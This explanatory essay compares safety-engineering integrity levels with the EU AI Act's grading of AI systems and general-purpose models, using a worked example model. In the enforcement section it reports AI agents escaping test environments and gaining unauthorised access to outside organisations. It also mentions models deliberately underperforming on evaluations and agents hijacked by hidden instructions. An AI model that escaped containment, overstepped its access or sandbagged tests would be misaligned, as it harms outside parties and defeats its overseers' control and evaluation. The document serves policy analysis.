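
Developers can also concentrate their safeguards on one kind of danger, such as help with biological weapons. They can test the model more thoroughly in that domain, restrict some answers to approved users and check relevant requests more carefully. The savings can resemble those from partitioning. Suppose a thorough check uses half as much computing power as producing the answer. Running it on every request increases computing use by 50%, while running it only on the 1% of requests that touch the domain adds 0.5%, plus the computing needed to identify those requests.

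The sorter now has the same role as the software that enforces a partition. A dangerous request that it misses never reaches the thorough check, so the sorter needs at least as much assurance as the check does. Its job is also harder than that of an operating system, which can determine from an address whether a program may use a piece of memory. A question about growing bacteria could come from a brewer, a vaccine researcher or somebody planning an attack, and the wording may not reveal which.

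Targeted safeguards are still worth having, because a developer can reduce a specific danger without showing that the rest of the model is harmless. But they don't justify a low grade for the rest. Careful safeguards against biological weapons provide no evidence about the advice the model gives nurses, or about hazards nobody has listed.

Safeguards outside the weights also protect only the systems that include them. A hospital supplier that installs a dose checker can count it as evidence for its own product, but the developer of the example model can't, because another customer may connect the same weights to a drug pump with no dose checker.

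## Grading a component before its use is known

Suppliers in conventional engineering also build parts without knowing how they will be used. A chip maker may sell the same microcontroller for brakes and for electric windows, and one operating system may run in several types of aircraft. The standards for cars, aircraft, medical software and computer security each offer a way to assess such a part. They differ mainly in who must find out how the part will be used and in what happens if nobody does.

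### Three deployments of the same weights

Suppose three companies build products on the example model without changing its weights. One product is a travel assistant that suggests routes and hotels to the public. Another is the hospital assistant, which advises nurses on triage, the order in which a doctor should see patients. The third is an agent that can send commands to a chemical plant, including ones that set the feed to a reactor.

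If the travel assistant makes a mistake, a customer may miss a flight. This costs money but injures nobody, so the assistant would normally get no safety level.

A mistake by the hospital assistant could leave a patient who is having a heart attack in the waiting room. The assistant only gives advice, but the international standard IEC 62304, *Medical device software* (2015), still covers it. The standard requires manufacturers to consider misleading information that could cause the wrong treatment. Since the patient could die, the assistant starts in class C, the highest of the three safety classes.

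The level of the plant agent depends on the rest of the plant. As in the earlier reactor example, the owner will tolerate 5×10^-5 bursts a year. If a dangerous command always bursts the vessel and nothing else protects it, the agent may send at most

5×10^-5 ÷ 8,760 = 5.7×10^-9 dangerous commands an hour,

which is SIL 4. If there is also an independent trip that fails on one demand in 2,000, the agent may send a dangerous command 0.1 times a year, or about 1.1×10^-5 times an hour. That is less demanding than SIL 1, so the agent needs no SIL, provided that it can't change the trip's settings.

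| Deployment | Result of a bad mistake | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Missed flight | None |
| Hospital assistant | Death of a patient | Class C |
| Plant agent without other protection | Burst reactor | SIL 4 |
| Plant agent with an independent SIL 3 trip | The trip almost always cuts off the feed | No SIL |

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives a similar example using a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply. In a factory, it mainly endangers maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to turn off its autonomy before they start work.

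### Cars: assume a use and let the carmaker check it

ISO 26262 calls a part that a supplier develops for no particular vehicle a "safety element out of context". The supplier starts by assuming a context. For example, a company that makes a motor-control chip might assume that the carmaker will use it to limit the motor's power, that this function is ASIL D, and that a separate circuit will cut the supply if the chip signals a fault. The company derives the chip's safety requirements from these assumptions and develops the chip to the assumed ASIL. It then hands over documents that, according to Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), include the assumptions, the safety requirements and analyses, and a safety manual on how to install and test the part.

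The carmaker then compares the assumptions with the real vehicle. According to chip maker Microchip's glossary, *Abbreviations and Definitions*, the company that integrates the chip is responsible for verifying and fulfilling every assumption. If an assumption doesn't match the vehicle, ISO 26262 calls for an impact analysis, as *Certify the Uncertified* (2022) explains. The mismatch may be harmless, or the vehicle or the part may need to change.

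Nouri and Warmuth (2023) surveyed companies about this method. They write that reusing parts saves a lot of time, effort and cost, but that knowledge of good practice is limited. McDermid and colleagues are more doubtful. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that a carmaker could fit to each wheel, to the rear wheels only, or to the rear axle with or without motors at the front. They found that dealing with this variety was more complex than analysing one actual design.

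The developer of the example model could assume that the model only gives written advice, that a person decides whether to follow it, and that a mistake can't injure anyone. Ordinary quality management would then be enough. The travel company can probably confirm all three assumptions. The hospital supplier can't confirm the third, and none holds for the plant agent. A chip maker whose assumptions failed could redo the requirements and design work at a higher ASIL. The developer has no comparable design for the weights, so most of the extra work would have to go into the product around them.

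ISO 21448, the companion standard for equipment that works as designed, has its own version of the method. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes how the supplier documents a component's weaknesses, the conditions that trigger them and how often they may occur. This version suits a language model better. The developer might report that the model misreads clinical notes more often when they contain unusual abbreviations, but the hospital supplier would still have to find out how common such notes are in its hospitals.

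### Aircraft: accept the part in one real project first

The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), which the FAA still lists as active guidance, covers software used in many aircraft, such as operating systems and libraries. It uses the objectives of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. The supplier declares the software's level, intended use and limitations. For each objective, it also states whether it seeks full, partial or no credit, what it assumes about the use, and what work remains for the integrator. The integrator has to confirm the assumptions and loses the credit if they are false. It then completes the remaining objectives, which usually include timing, memory and integration tests on the actual equipment.

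The FAA accepts a component only after approving a real product that contains it, and then writes an acceptance letter that later projects can use. The first project probably needs extra resources, and later ones should need fewer. *Reusable Software Components* (2005), an article about the FAA's guidance in the trade magazine Aviation Today, explains that an integrator can take credit for the original work without necessarily seeing it. But the letter states that acceptance in one project is not approval in any other, and each new integrator has to examine the safety of its own installation.

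If the travel assistant were the example model's first project, the letter would describe software with no effect on safety and would be almost useless to the hospital and the plant. If the hospital assistant came first, the travel company could reuse much of the evidence, but the plant owner could reuse less, because tests of advice to nurses show very little about commands to a reactor.

The FAA's other conditions would also be hard to meet. The component must stay unchanged, but AI developers often update their models. The supplier must keep a list of everyone who uses the component and share problem reports with them, which it can't do once it has published the weights. The integrator must handle deactivated code, the functions its product doesn't use. A manual can explain how to turn these off in a software library, but not in the example model.

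Other parts of the guidance would work well for AI. A table of what the developer has shown and what remains to be done would help any hospital supplier. The FAA also lets a supplier keep sensitive data in escrow, where the authorities can inspect it, instead of giving it to every customer. An AI developer could do the same with details of its training data.

### Medical software: the highest class by default

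The Johner Institute, which advises makers of medical devices, explains that IEC 62304 puts software in class C if the manufacturer doesn't classify it. Class A is for software that can't cause injury, class B for software that can't cause serious injury, and class C for everything else. For class A, manufacturers mainly document requirements, system tests and release. Class B adds the architecture and more verification, and class C adds the detailed design.

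To choose a class, manufacturers set the probability of software failure at 1 and consider what would happen next. The class can therefore be lower if something outside the software would prevent the harm, such as a mechanical stop, a second software system on separate hardware, or a person who checks the result. A monitor inside the same software system doesn't lower the class. The manufacturer has to show that the outside control works, which for a human check usually means a usability test. The hospital supplier could give nurses realistic cases with some bad advice mixed in and count how often they notice it, though they might notice it less often after months of good advice.

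IEC 62304 doesn't cover the travel assistant or the plant agent. If a regulator applied its default to all AI products, all three deployments would start at the highest grade, and each company would have to justify a lower one. The travel company could easily explain why a bad itinerary doesn't injure people. The plant owner would point to the plant's safety trip. The advantage of this rule is that no company gets a low grade just by failing to investigate.

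The Johner Institute doubts that the lower classes save much. It says that arguing about the class sometimes takes more time than a lower class would save, and recommends developing all software professionally, which it thinks satisfies class C anyway. The standard's next edition may reduce the three classes to two, but in July 2026 the institute thought that edition might not appear until 2029.

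The default also helps only if somebody recognises the software as medical. *When is Software a Medical Device?* (2022) describes how EU medical device law sharply separates software intended for medical use from general-purpose software. The hospital assistant counts as medical, but a general chatbot that a nurse opens on a phone does not, even if it runs on the same weights and gives the same advice.

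The hospital supplier also can't pass responsibility back to the model's developer. *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (2021) applies the standard's rules on "software of unknown provenance" to third-party machine learning models. The device manufacturer has to check whether published faults affect its product, manage the risk from changes, and keep a register of such components. These duties depend on the developer publishing its model's faults and announcing changes.

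### Computer security: assume the surroundings are right

Evaluators who use Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for the security of IT products, examine a product but not its surroundings. The document that defines the evaluation lists assumptions about those surroundings, such as that users have been trained or that nobody will connect the product to an untrusted network. Evaluators can object to unrealistic assumptions, but they accept the rest without testing them, and the customer has to make them true. The standard allows no assumptions about the product's own behaviour, because that is what the evaluators are checking.

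Suppose the example model passes an evaluation that assumes trained users and no untrusted network. The travel assistant violates both assumptions because anyone can use it over the internet. The hospital assistant has trained users, but it may read messages patients send from outside. The plant agent could satisfy both if the owner isolates the control network. The evaluation would then fit the most dangerous deployment best, because its assumptions are about the model's surroundings, not how much harm a mistake could do.

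The hospital supplier could also submit its own product for evaluation. If the supplier can't get evidence about a third-party component, it has to treat that component as part of the product's surroundings and assume that it works as intended. The evaluators might then check the login system and the dose checker thoroughly but assume that the model works. The certificate would be accurate, but it wouldn't help a hospital decide whether to trust the model's advice.

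### What the three strategies cost

A grader can set a model's assurance level for its worst credible use, set it for an assumed use, or leave grading to each company that deploys the model. To compare the costs, suppose that 1,000 products use the model and 20 of them need the high level. Suppose also that assuring the model costs 1 unit at a low level and 10 at a high level, and that checking a list of assumptions costs 0.1.

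| Strategy | Developer's cost | Deployers' cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst credible use | 10 | 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 | 110 |
| Assumed low-risk use | 1 | 1,000 × 0.1 + 20 × 10 = 300 | 301 |
| Each deployer grades | 0 | 980 × 1 + 20 × 10 = 1,180 | 1,180 |

On these figures, grading for the worst use is the cheapest option, because the developer does the expensive work once. The travel company pays for rigor it doesn't need, but only a small share. However, the developer probably can't do this work at any price. To support the unprotected plant agent's target with 95% confidence, it would need more than 500 million hours of testing, or 60,000 years, without one dangerous command. *Assured autonomy* (2025) argues that nothing forces a model trained by imitation to respect hard limits, and quotes the researcher Missy Cummings's view that generative AI is too dangerous for safety-critical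 systems. If Cummings is right, no general-purpose model can earn the worst-case grade, and a strict regulator would have to refuse the travel assistant too. The developer could reply that no sensible owner would run a reactor without an automatic shutdown, so the use isn't credible. I would accept that argument, but a developer that excludes uses in this way has started grading for an assumed use.

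Grading for an assumed use costs the developer little, but the developer also writes the assumptions and so has a reason to choose undemanding ones. The strategy relies on the 20 high-risk companies noticing that the assumptions don't fit them. If ten of them don't notice, ten dangerous products go on sale without the assurance they need, and the total cost falls from 301 to 201 only because that assurance was skipped.

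Deployers know their own settings, but if each one grades the model, they repeat each other's work, usually without access to the weights or the training data. McDermid and colleagues point out that traditional safety analysis requires visibility of the design. Testing for some dangers would also be nobody's responsibility. A travel company, for example, is unlikely to test whether its assistant can help someone make a biological weapon.

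### Writing assumptions for open-ended inputs

The supplier of a safety element out of context should verify it in every possible configuration or justify the gaps, according to *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage* (2024). A chip with 20 on/off settings has 2^20 configurations, or about a million, which automated tools may well be able to cover. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens. The developer can test almost none of them and has little basis for arguing that the model will behave similarly on the rest.

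But a list of assumptions doesn't have to cover individual prompts. Automated driving engineers define an operational design domain, the roads, weather and speeds a car can handle. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes doing the same for general models, and argues that insisting on evaluating every conceivable task first would be unproductive. The hospital supplier could limit its assistant to use by trained nurses, for adult emergency patients, with notes in English.

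Somebody then has to notice when the assistant leaves this domain. According to *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), if an agent acts outside its certified domain, every guarantee that depends on the domain becomes invalid. The subject of a conversation is harder to measure than the speed of a car. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether language models with an assigned purpose refuse questions outside it. Even the best were far from reliable, although changing the prompt helped substantially. Newer models may do better, but the travel company would need evidence about the one it uses.

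*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) offers stronger evidence of this kind. Its method gives an upper bound on the probability that a narrow-purpose model produces text outside its domain, even if a user is trying to make it do so. Such a bound could support an assumption that the travel assistant talks only about travel. It wouldn't help with triage in the same way, because bad advice about chest pain is still within the domain.

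So a developer can write the part of the list that covers which tools the model may use, who receives its output and which commands the equipment will accept. An integrator can check all of these. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on agents that run computer networks, finds that reliability depends critically on the control system around the model, especially as agents gain the power to change things. It treats restricted tool interfaces, independent checks and the ability to undo actions as forms of assurance. But the developer can't write a dependable list of what people will ask. The plant agent, with its small set of commands, is therefore easier to describe than the travel assistant, even though the plant agent is much more dangerous.

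### Harm without failure

Integrity levels address failure, but in misuse the harm comes from a model that competently does what its user asked, such as writing malware for a criminal. The developer could count this as a failure to refuse, and treat refusal as a safety function with a failure rate. This is a useful way to think about safeguards, but it doesn't explain how much harm follows when they fail. That depends on the model's ability, which reduces the danger from mistakes but increases the danger from misuse. If the developer makes the model better at medicine and programming, the hospital assistant makes fewer mistakes, but the criminal gets better malware.

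The three deployments also rank differently when the concern is misuse. The travel assistant has no safety level, but anonymous members of the public can use the model's abilities through it, while the plant agent may take instructions only from a few operators whom the owner has vetted. Someone seeking help with a crime would find the travel assistant much easier to reach.

Failure rates are also less reassuring when somebody is trying to cause the failure. Suppose a filter misses one harmful request in 1,000. If an attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

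1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%,

and after 3,000 attempts it is 95%. Real attackers can learn from each refusal, so they may need fewer. The pressure in a reactor doesn't look for the one demand in 2,000 on which the trip will fail.

### Grading by the strength of the attacker

IEC 62443, a series of standards for protecting industrial control systems, grades security by the attacker that a system should withstand:

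| Security level | Protection against |
|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or accidental violations |
| SL 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple methods, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| SL 3 | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources, specialised skills and moderate motivation |
| SL 4 | Sophisticated attacks with extensive resources, specialised skills and high motivation |

The series also defines separate levels for what an owner needs in one part of a plant, what a product can provide, and what the finished installation achieves. A supplier can therefore rate a product before knowing where it will be used. If the plant owner needs SL 3 around the reactor, but an attacker could take over the agent by hiding instructions in a maintenance report, the owner knows it has to add protection or keep the agent away from the reactor.

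This works for attacks on the plant through the agent. It works less well when the model is the attacker's tool and the victims are elsewhere. A government weapons programme already employs specialists and may gain little from a chatbot, while an amateur could gain a lot. The most valuable safeguards may therefore be those that stop people with few skills and resources, which roughly corresponds to SL 2. But once an expert publishes a prompt that gets past the safeguards, an amateur can copy it, so the developer can't assume that unskilled attackers will use only simple methods.

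### Upstream and system-level safety

McDermid and colleagues call traditional safety engineering "downstream" because it starts from the hazards of a whole system in the setting where people will use it. They call AI developers' safety work on models "upstream". Developers start from what a model can do, test this with evaluations and simulated attacks, and use the results to refine the model. They also consider harms beyond physical injury, such as political manipulation, and have to keep up with models that change quickly. McDermid and colleagues know of no underlying science for upstream safety comparable to the analysis of causes and failures in traditional engineering.

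They argue that a dangerous ability, such as automating cyberattacks, is neither a hazard nor a failure in the traditional sense. They compare it to a single event with far-reaching effects, such as an aircraft engine bursting and cutting power, fuel and hydraulic lines at once. In the traditional view, nobody can judge the risk without knowing the application. A model that can act autonomously might do serious damage, search for signs of cancer or produce pictures of cats.

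The two fields also expect very different failure rates. Safety engineers may aim for one unsafe failure in a million operations or fewer, while in some evaluations tens of percent of attempts to bypass models' safeguards have succeeded. McDermid and colleagues say that even this gap is hard to interpret, because the acceptable failure rate depends on the context of use, which developers' frameworks largely leave out.

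This criticism is fair for the hospital and the plant, where somebody can supply the context. It is weaker for misuse, because the attacker chooses the context and keeps it secret. The travel company can describe its typical customers but not the one who wants malware, so the developer has to assess the model's ability to write malware without knowing how it will be used. McDermid and colleagues want upstream work to inform the analysis of particular systems and also to continue in its own right, because some harmful uses fall outside every industry regulator's field. A maritime authority can assess a model that plans voyages, for example, but it has neither the legal power nor the capacity to deal with one that people use to influence elections.

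## How the EU AI Act sorts systems by use and models by capability

The EU AI Act grades AI systems by intended use and general-purpose models by capability, under separate rules. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal covered only systems. According to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the European Parliament and the member states' governments added a chapter on general-purpose models before the EU published the law in July 2024.

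### Sorting systems by intended purpose

Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops or commissions a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. An organisation that uses the system in its work is a deployer. The provider's statements about a system, in advertisements as well as manuals, determine its intended purpose. A company that markets a chatbot for screening job applicants must therefore follow the rules on recruitment even if its instructions don't mention recruitment.

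The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk for AI systems. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. High-risk systems are legal but subject to most of the Act's requirements. Some less risky systems, such as customer service chatbots, only have to make clear to people that they are AI. The rest, such as spam filters, are subject to almost no requirements.

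An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on lifts, toys and medical devices. In the 2024 text, this applies only if those laws also require an outside body to assess the product.

A system can also be high-risk because Annex III lists its use. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Within each area it names particular uses, such as credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients under essential services.

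The three products built on the example model come out in a different order from the one that safety engineers would give them:

| Deployment | Level from hazard analysis | Class under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | None | Transparency duties only |
| Hospital assistant | Class C | High-risk |
| Plant agent without other protection | SIL 4 | Possibly not high-risk |

Annex III lists emergency triage, so the hospital assistant is easy to classify. The plant agent is harder because the entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not in chemical plants. The product-safety route would cover the agent only if it counted as a safety component of regulated equipment, such as a pressure vessel, that needs an outside assessment. Laws on industrial accidents would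 still apply to the plant, but the Act might add no further requirements.

Even an agent that sets the chlorine dose in a town's water supply could fall outside Annex III. Recital 55 of the Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but are not necessary for it to function, such as water-pressure monitors. Under that description, an AI alarm that watches for an overdose is high-risk, while the agent that could cause the overdose may not be, even though an engineer deriving an integrity level would be concerned about both.

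### Exemptions and duties for high-risk systems

A use listed in Annex III is not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision. The Act lists four such cases: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. A tool that puts triage notes into a standard format would probably be exempt, but the hospital assistant would not, because its advice is meant to affect which patient goes first.

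The provider itself decides whether an exemption applies and must document its reasons. This brings back some of the judgement that a list is supposed to remove, and the provider saves money if it decides the exemption applies.

A provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and make the system record events. It must give deployers usable instructions and design the system so that people can oversee it. The system must also be suitably accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks. Before selling the system, the provider must assess whether it meets these requirements. For most uses in Annex III, the provider does this alone. DO-178C is stricter at its higher levels because it requires independent checks, although the checkers may work for the same company.

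### Sorting models by capability

The example model has no single intended purpose, so these rules can't grade it. For such a model, the Act starts from whether it is general-purpose. As an indication, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that meets these criteria may still be too specialised to count, and one trained with less compute may be general enough.

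Article 53 sets the basic duties. The provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and tell downstream companies what the model can and can't do. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of free and open-source models can skip the documentation unless the model is in the upper tier.

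Article 51 creates that upper tier, for models with systemic risk. A model belongs there if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 51*). High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

This definition is relative to other models, unlike an integrity level. A reactor trip stays at SIL 3 when somebody else builds a more dangerous reactor. Under Article 51, a model that was among the most capable in 2025 could in principle leave the upper tier because later models overtook it, even though it could still help someone do all the same things.

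The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, which avoids measuring capability in every case. The merits of this threshold depend on how well compute predicts ability. The example model crossed it 28% of the way through training, after about 4.2 trillion tokens. The developer could have calculated before training began that the model would cross the threshold, and it has to tell the Commission within two weeks of knowing this, so it can't wait until the model crosses.

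With the notification, the developer can argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The European Commission explains that the extra duties end when it tells the developer it has accepted the argument. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The presumption therefore works rather like the class C default in IEC 62304, except that a model below 10^25 FLOP gets the lower tier without any justification.

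### Designation and the reach criterion

The Commission can correct for this by designating a smaller model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 independent experts to this panel. For each designation, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's copy of the list, *Annex XIII*, begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, the training compute and the types of input and output. It then lists results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, followed by the model's reach and its number of registered end users.

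Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market because of its reach once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Reach and user numbers are the criteria most informative about how people use the model. They serve a similar role to exposure in ISO 26262 but are much cruder, because 10,000 companies making recipe apps count the same as 10,000 hospitals. They also work poorly for models with published weights, which people can download and copy without registering.

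The Act leaves unclear whether popularity alone could put a model in the upper tier. Article 51 allows designation for an equivalent "impact", which suggests that it could. But the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, which only models that match the most advanced ones have. The provider of a weak but very popular model could argue that the model has no systemic risk to assess. The Commission could answer that this reading would leave the word "impact" in Article 51 with no effect.

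Article 55 adds four duties for providers of upper-tier models, including open-source ones. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse.

### When a general-purpose model meets a high-risk use

The hospital supplier that builds a triage assistant on the example model is the provider of a high-risk system from the start. The model's developer keeps its own duties, which include giving the supplier information about the model. Article 25 also requires the supplier and the developer to agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier needs. This requirement applies to the developer even if it publishes the model under an open-source licence.

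Under Article 25, someone who changes the purpose of a finished AI system in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. For example, a hospital would become the provider if it set up a general office chatbot to rank emergency patients. The chatbot company would no longer be the provider of that system, but it must cooperate and supply information and reasonable technical access.

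A company that provides a chatbot can avoid the duty to hand over documentation by clearly stating in its terms of service that nobody may turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. A hospital that uses the chatbot then has much less to check than a carmaker that receives a part under ISO 26262. The statement also does little about a nurse who uses the chatbot for triage without telling anyone, because the hospital may not know that it has a high-risk system.

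The two grades don't affect each other. The example model stays in the tier set by its capabilities even if 20 hospitals and power companies put it to high-risk uses. If the travel company uses a systemic-risk model, its assistant is still subject only to transparency duties. The Act has no counterpart to the highest-level rule for shared components in conventional engineering. A general-purpose model below the upper tier could be part of many high-risk systems, and its developer would still have to provide little more than documentation. A company that fine-tunes the model doesn't normally become its provider either, because the Commission sets the threshold for that at one-third of the original training compute.

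### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 doesn't specify how much evaluation is enough. The European Commission addresses this through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission accepts adherence as a way to show compliance, and a company that chooses another way must explain why it is adequate. The chapters on transparency and copyright cover all general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter covers only the upper tier.

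Signatories to the safety chapter write a framework that describes how they will assess and reduce systemic risks. These must include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. For each of these, signatories define measurable "systemic risk tiers". The tiers must describe what a model can do, but may also include other measures, such as its tendencies or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Signatories explain what safeguards each tier needs and estimate when a model will reach the next one. Before releasing a model, they decide whether its risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin, and send the AI Office a report.

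The Code thus divides the Act's single upper tier into finer tiers, which makes the scheme look more like SILs. But each company defines its own tiers, so two developers could put the same model in different tiers for help with biological weapons, and both could comply if they justified their choices.

Under the Code's elicitation requirement, signatories must test what a model can do using state-of-the-art methods, such as better prompts, tools, fine-tuning and more computing power for each answer. Their tests must at least match what realistic attackers could get the model to do, and give it at least the tools it will have in normal use. They must also guard against a model that deliberately performs badly on tests. Suppose the example model completes 5% of a set of hacking tasks with a simple prompt, but 40% with good tools and repeated attempts. If criminals could plausibly build those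 tools, the developer can't base the model's tier on the 5% result.

A company that follows a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that the EU has requested and officially listed, is presumed to comply with the law. The Code is not a harmonised standard, and the European Parliament Research Service notes that it gives no such presumption. The Service also notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested a standard for general-purpose models.

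### Legislated lists and hazard analysis

Engineers analyse each system and then choose among four or five levels. The Act's legislators sorted systems in advance, and into only two classes, high-risk or not. The provider still has to analyse risks, but only after its product has been classed as high-risk because it is on the list. An exemption may apply if that analysis finds very little danger, but a plant owner's finding that the agent could burst a reactor would not add the agent to the list.

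Predictability is a good reason to use lists. A start-up that wants to sell exam-grading software can read Annex III before writing any code and learn that its product will be high-risk, whereas under ISO 26262 experts can disagree about every rating. A list also gives a company less room to argue that its product belongs in a lower class, and it lets legislators include harms that engineers have no failure rates for, such as being unfairly refused a loan. Elected politicians arguably should decide how serious those harms are.

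Lists can also save money. Suppose again that 1,000 companies build products on one model, with low assurance costing 1 unit and high assurance 10. If each company needs a hazard analysis costing 0.5 units to find its level, the total is 500. Reading a list might cost each company 0.01 units, for a total of 10. If the list wrongly puts 30 harmless products in the high class, their makers waste 9 units each, or 270 in total, and the list is still cheaper by 220. But if it leaves out five products like the plant agent, those products go on sale with too little assurance, and the calculation doesn't include the injuries they cause.

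Because there are only two classes, classification errors have larger consequences. A company whose system falls just inside Annex III has the full set of duties, while one whose system falls just outside has almost none. The Act does let providers consider a system's intended purpose when deciding how to meet each requirement, so a CV sorter need not produce the same evidence as a triage assistant. Even so, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) identifies overregulation and the burden on high-risk systems as the Act's main faults.

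The Act's list of high-risk uses and its compute threshold for models also go out of date, and updating either takes longer than a plant owner needs to connect an agent to a reactor. The Commission can add uses to Annex III within the eight existing areas, but only new legislation can add a ninth area. The Commission must update the threshold when technology changes.

### The 2026 amendments and the timetable

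The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply in August 2026 for systems listed in Annex III and in August 2027 for systems in products.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
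| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and most other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models sold before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems under the product-safety route |

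Missing standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament Research Service reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first harmonised standard for AI providers, on quality management, only in October 2026. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU merely gained time.

The Omnibus also changed the product-safety route. The law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that AI in machinery will mainly follow the machinery rules, and that the Commission must add the relevant AI requirements to those rules by August 2028. Where a product law lets manufacturers assess their own products against harmonised standards, high-risk AI inside the product no longer triggers an outside assessment by itself. For other products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 which of the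 Act's duties can be replaced by product rules that protect people at least as well.

As a result, the EU is enforcing the rules for models well before those for high-risk systems. The developer of the example model already has to assess systemic risks. The hospital supplier has until at least December 2027 to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, although medical device law applies to it in the meantime.

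### The first enforcement cases

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission sent its first demands for information in August, and Euronews reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

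Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, describes the incidents that led to the inquiry. In the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which the office found insufficient. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that Google reported a similar incident in September.

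The Commission has not announced formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that proceedings could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Act's research exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the companies had meant these tests to stay contained. However, Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as its sale or use. People familiar with the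 matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The outcome may depend on whether each model tested was a version of one already on sale or a new, unreleased one.

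## Training-compute thresholds

The EU's 10^25 FLOP limit is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer takes on extra duties. Several American laws and proposals use one too. Legislators like compute because a developer can calculate it before training begins, before anyone can test the model or ask customers how they use it. It is much less clear that a compute threshold separates dangerous models from the rest, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 have added to the doubts.

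### Two ways of counting

The usual formula for a dense model multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens, and then by six. When the network processes a token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Training also needs a pass backwards through the network to work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. For the example model, the total is

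6 × 4×10^11 × 1.5×10^13 = 3.6×10^25 FLOP.

A developer can also count from the hardware. Suppose it uses 16,000 chips for 70 days, or about 6.05 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second but achieves only 40% of that, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. The total is then

16,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 6.05×10^6 ≈ 3.9×10^25 FLOP.

The hardware total is about 8% higher, perhaps because it includes work that the formula leaves out, such as repeating steps after a crash. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that such details are not critical, because the compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Both totals for the example model are well above 10^25 and well below 10^26.

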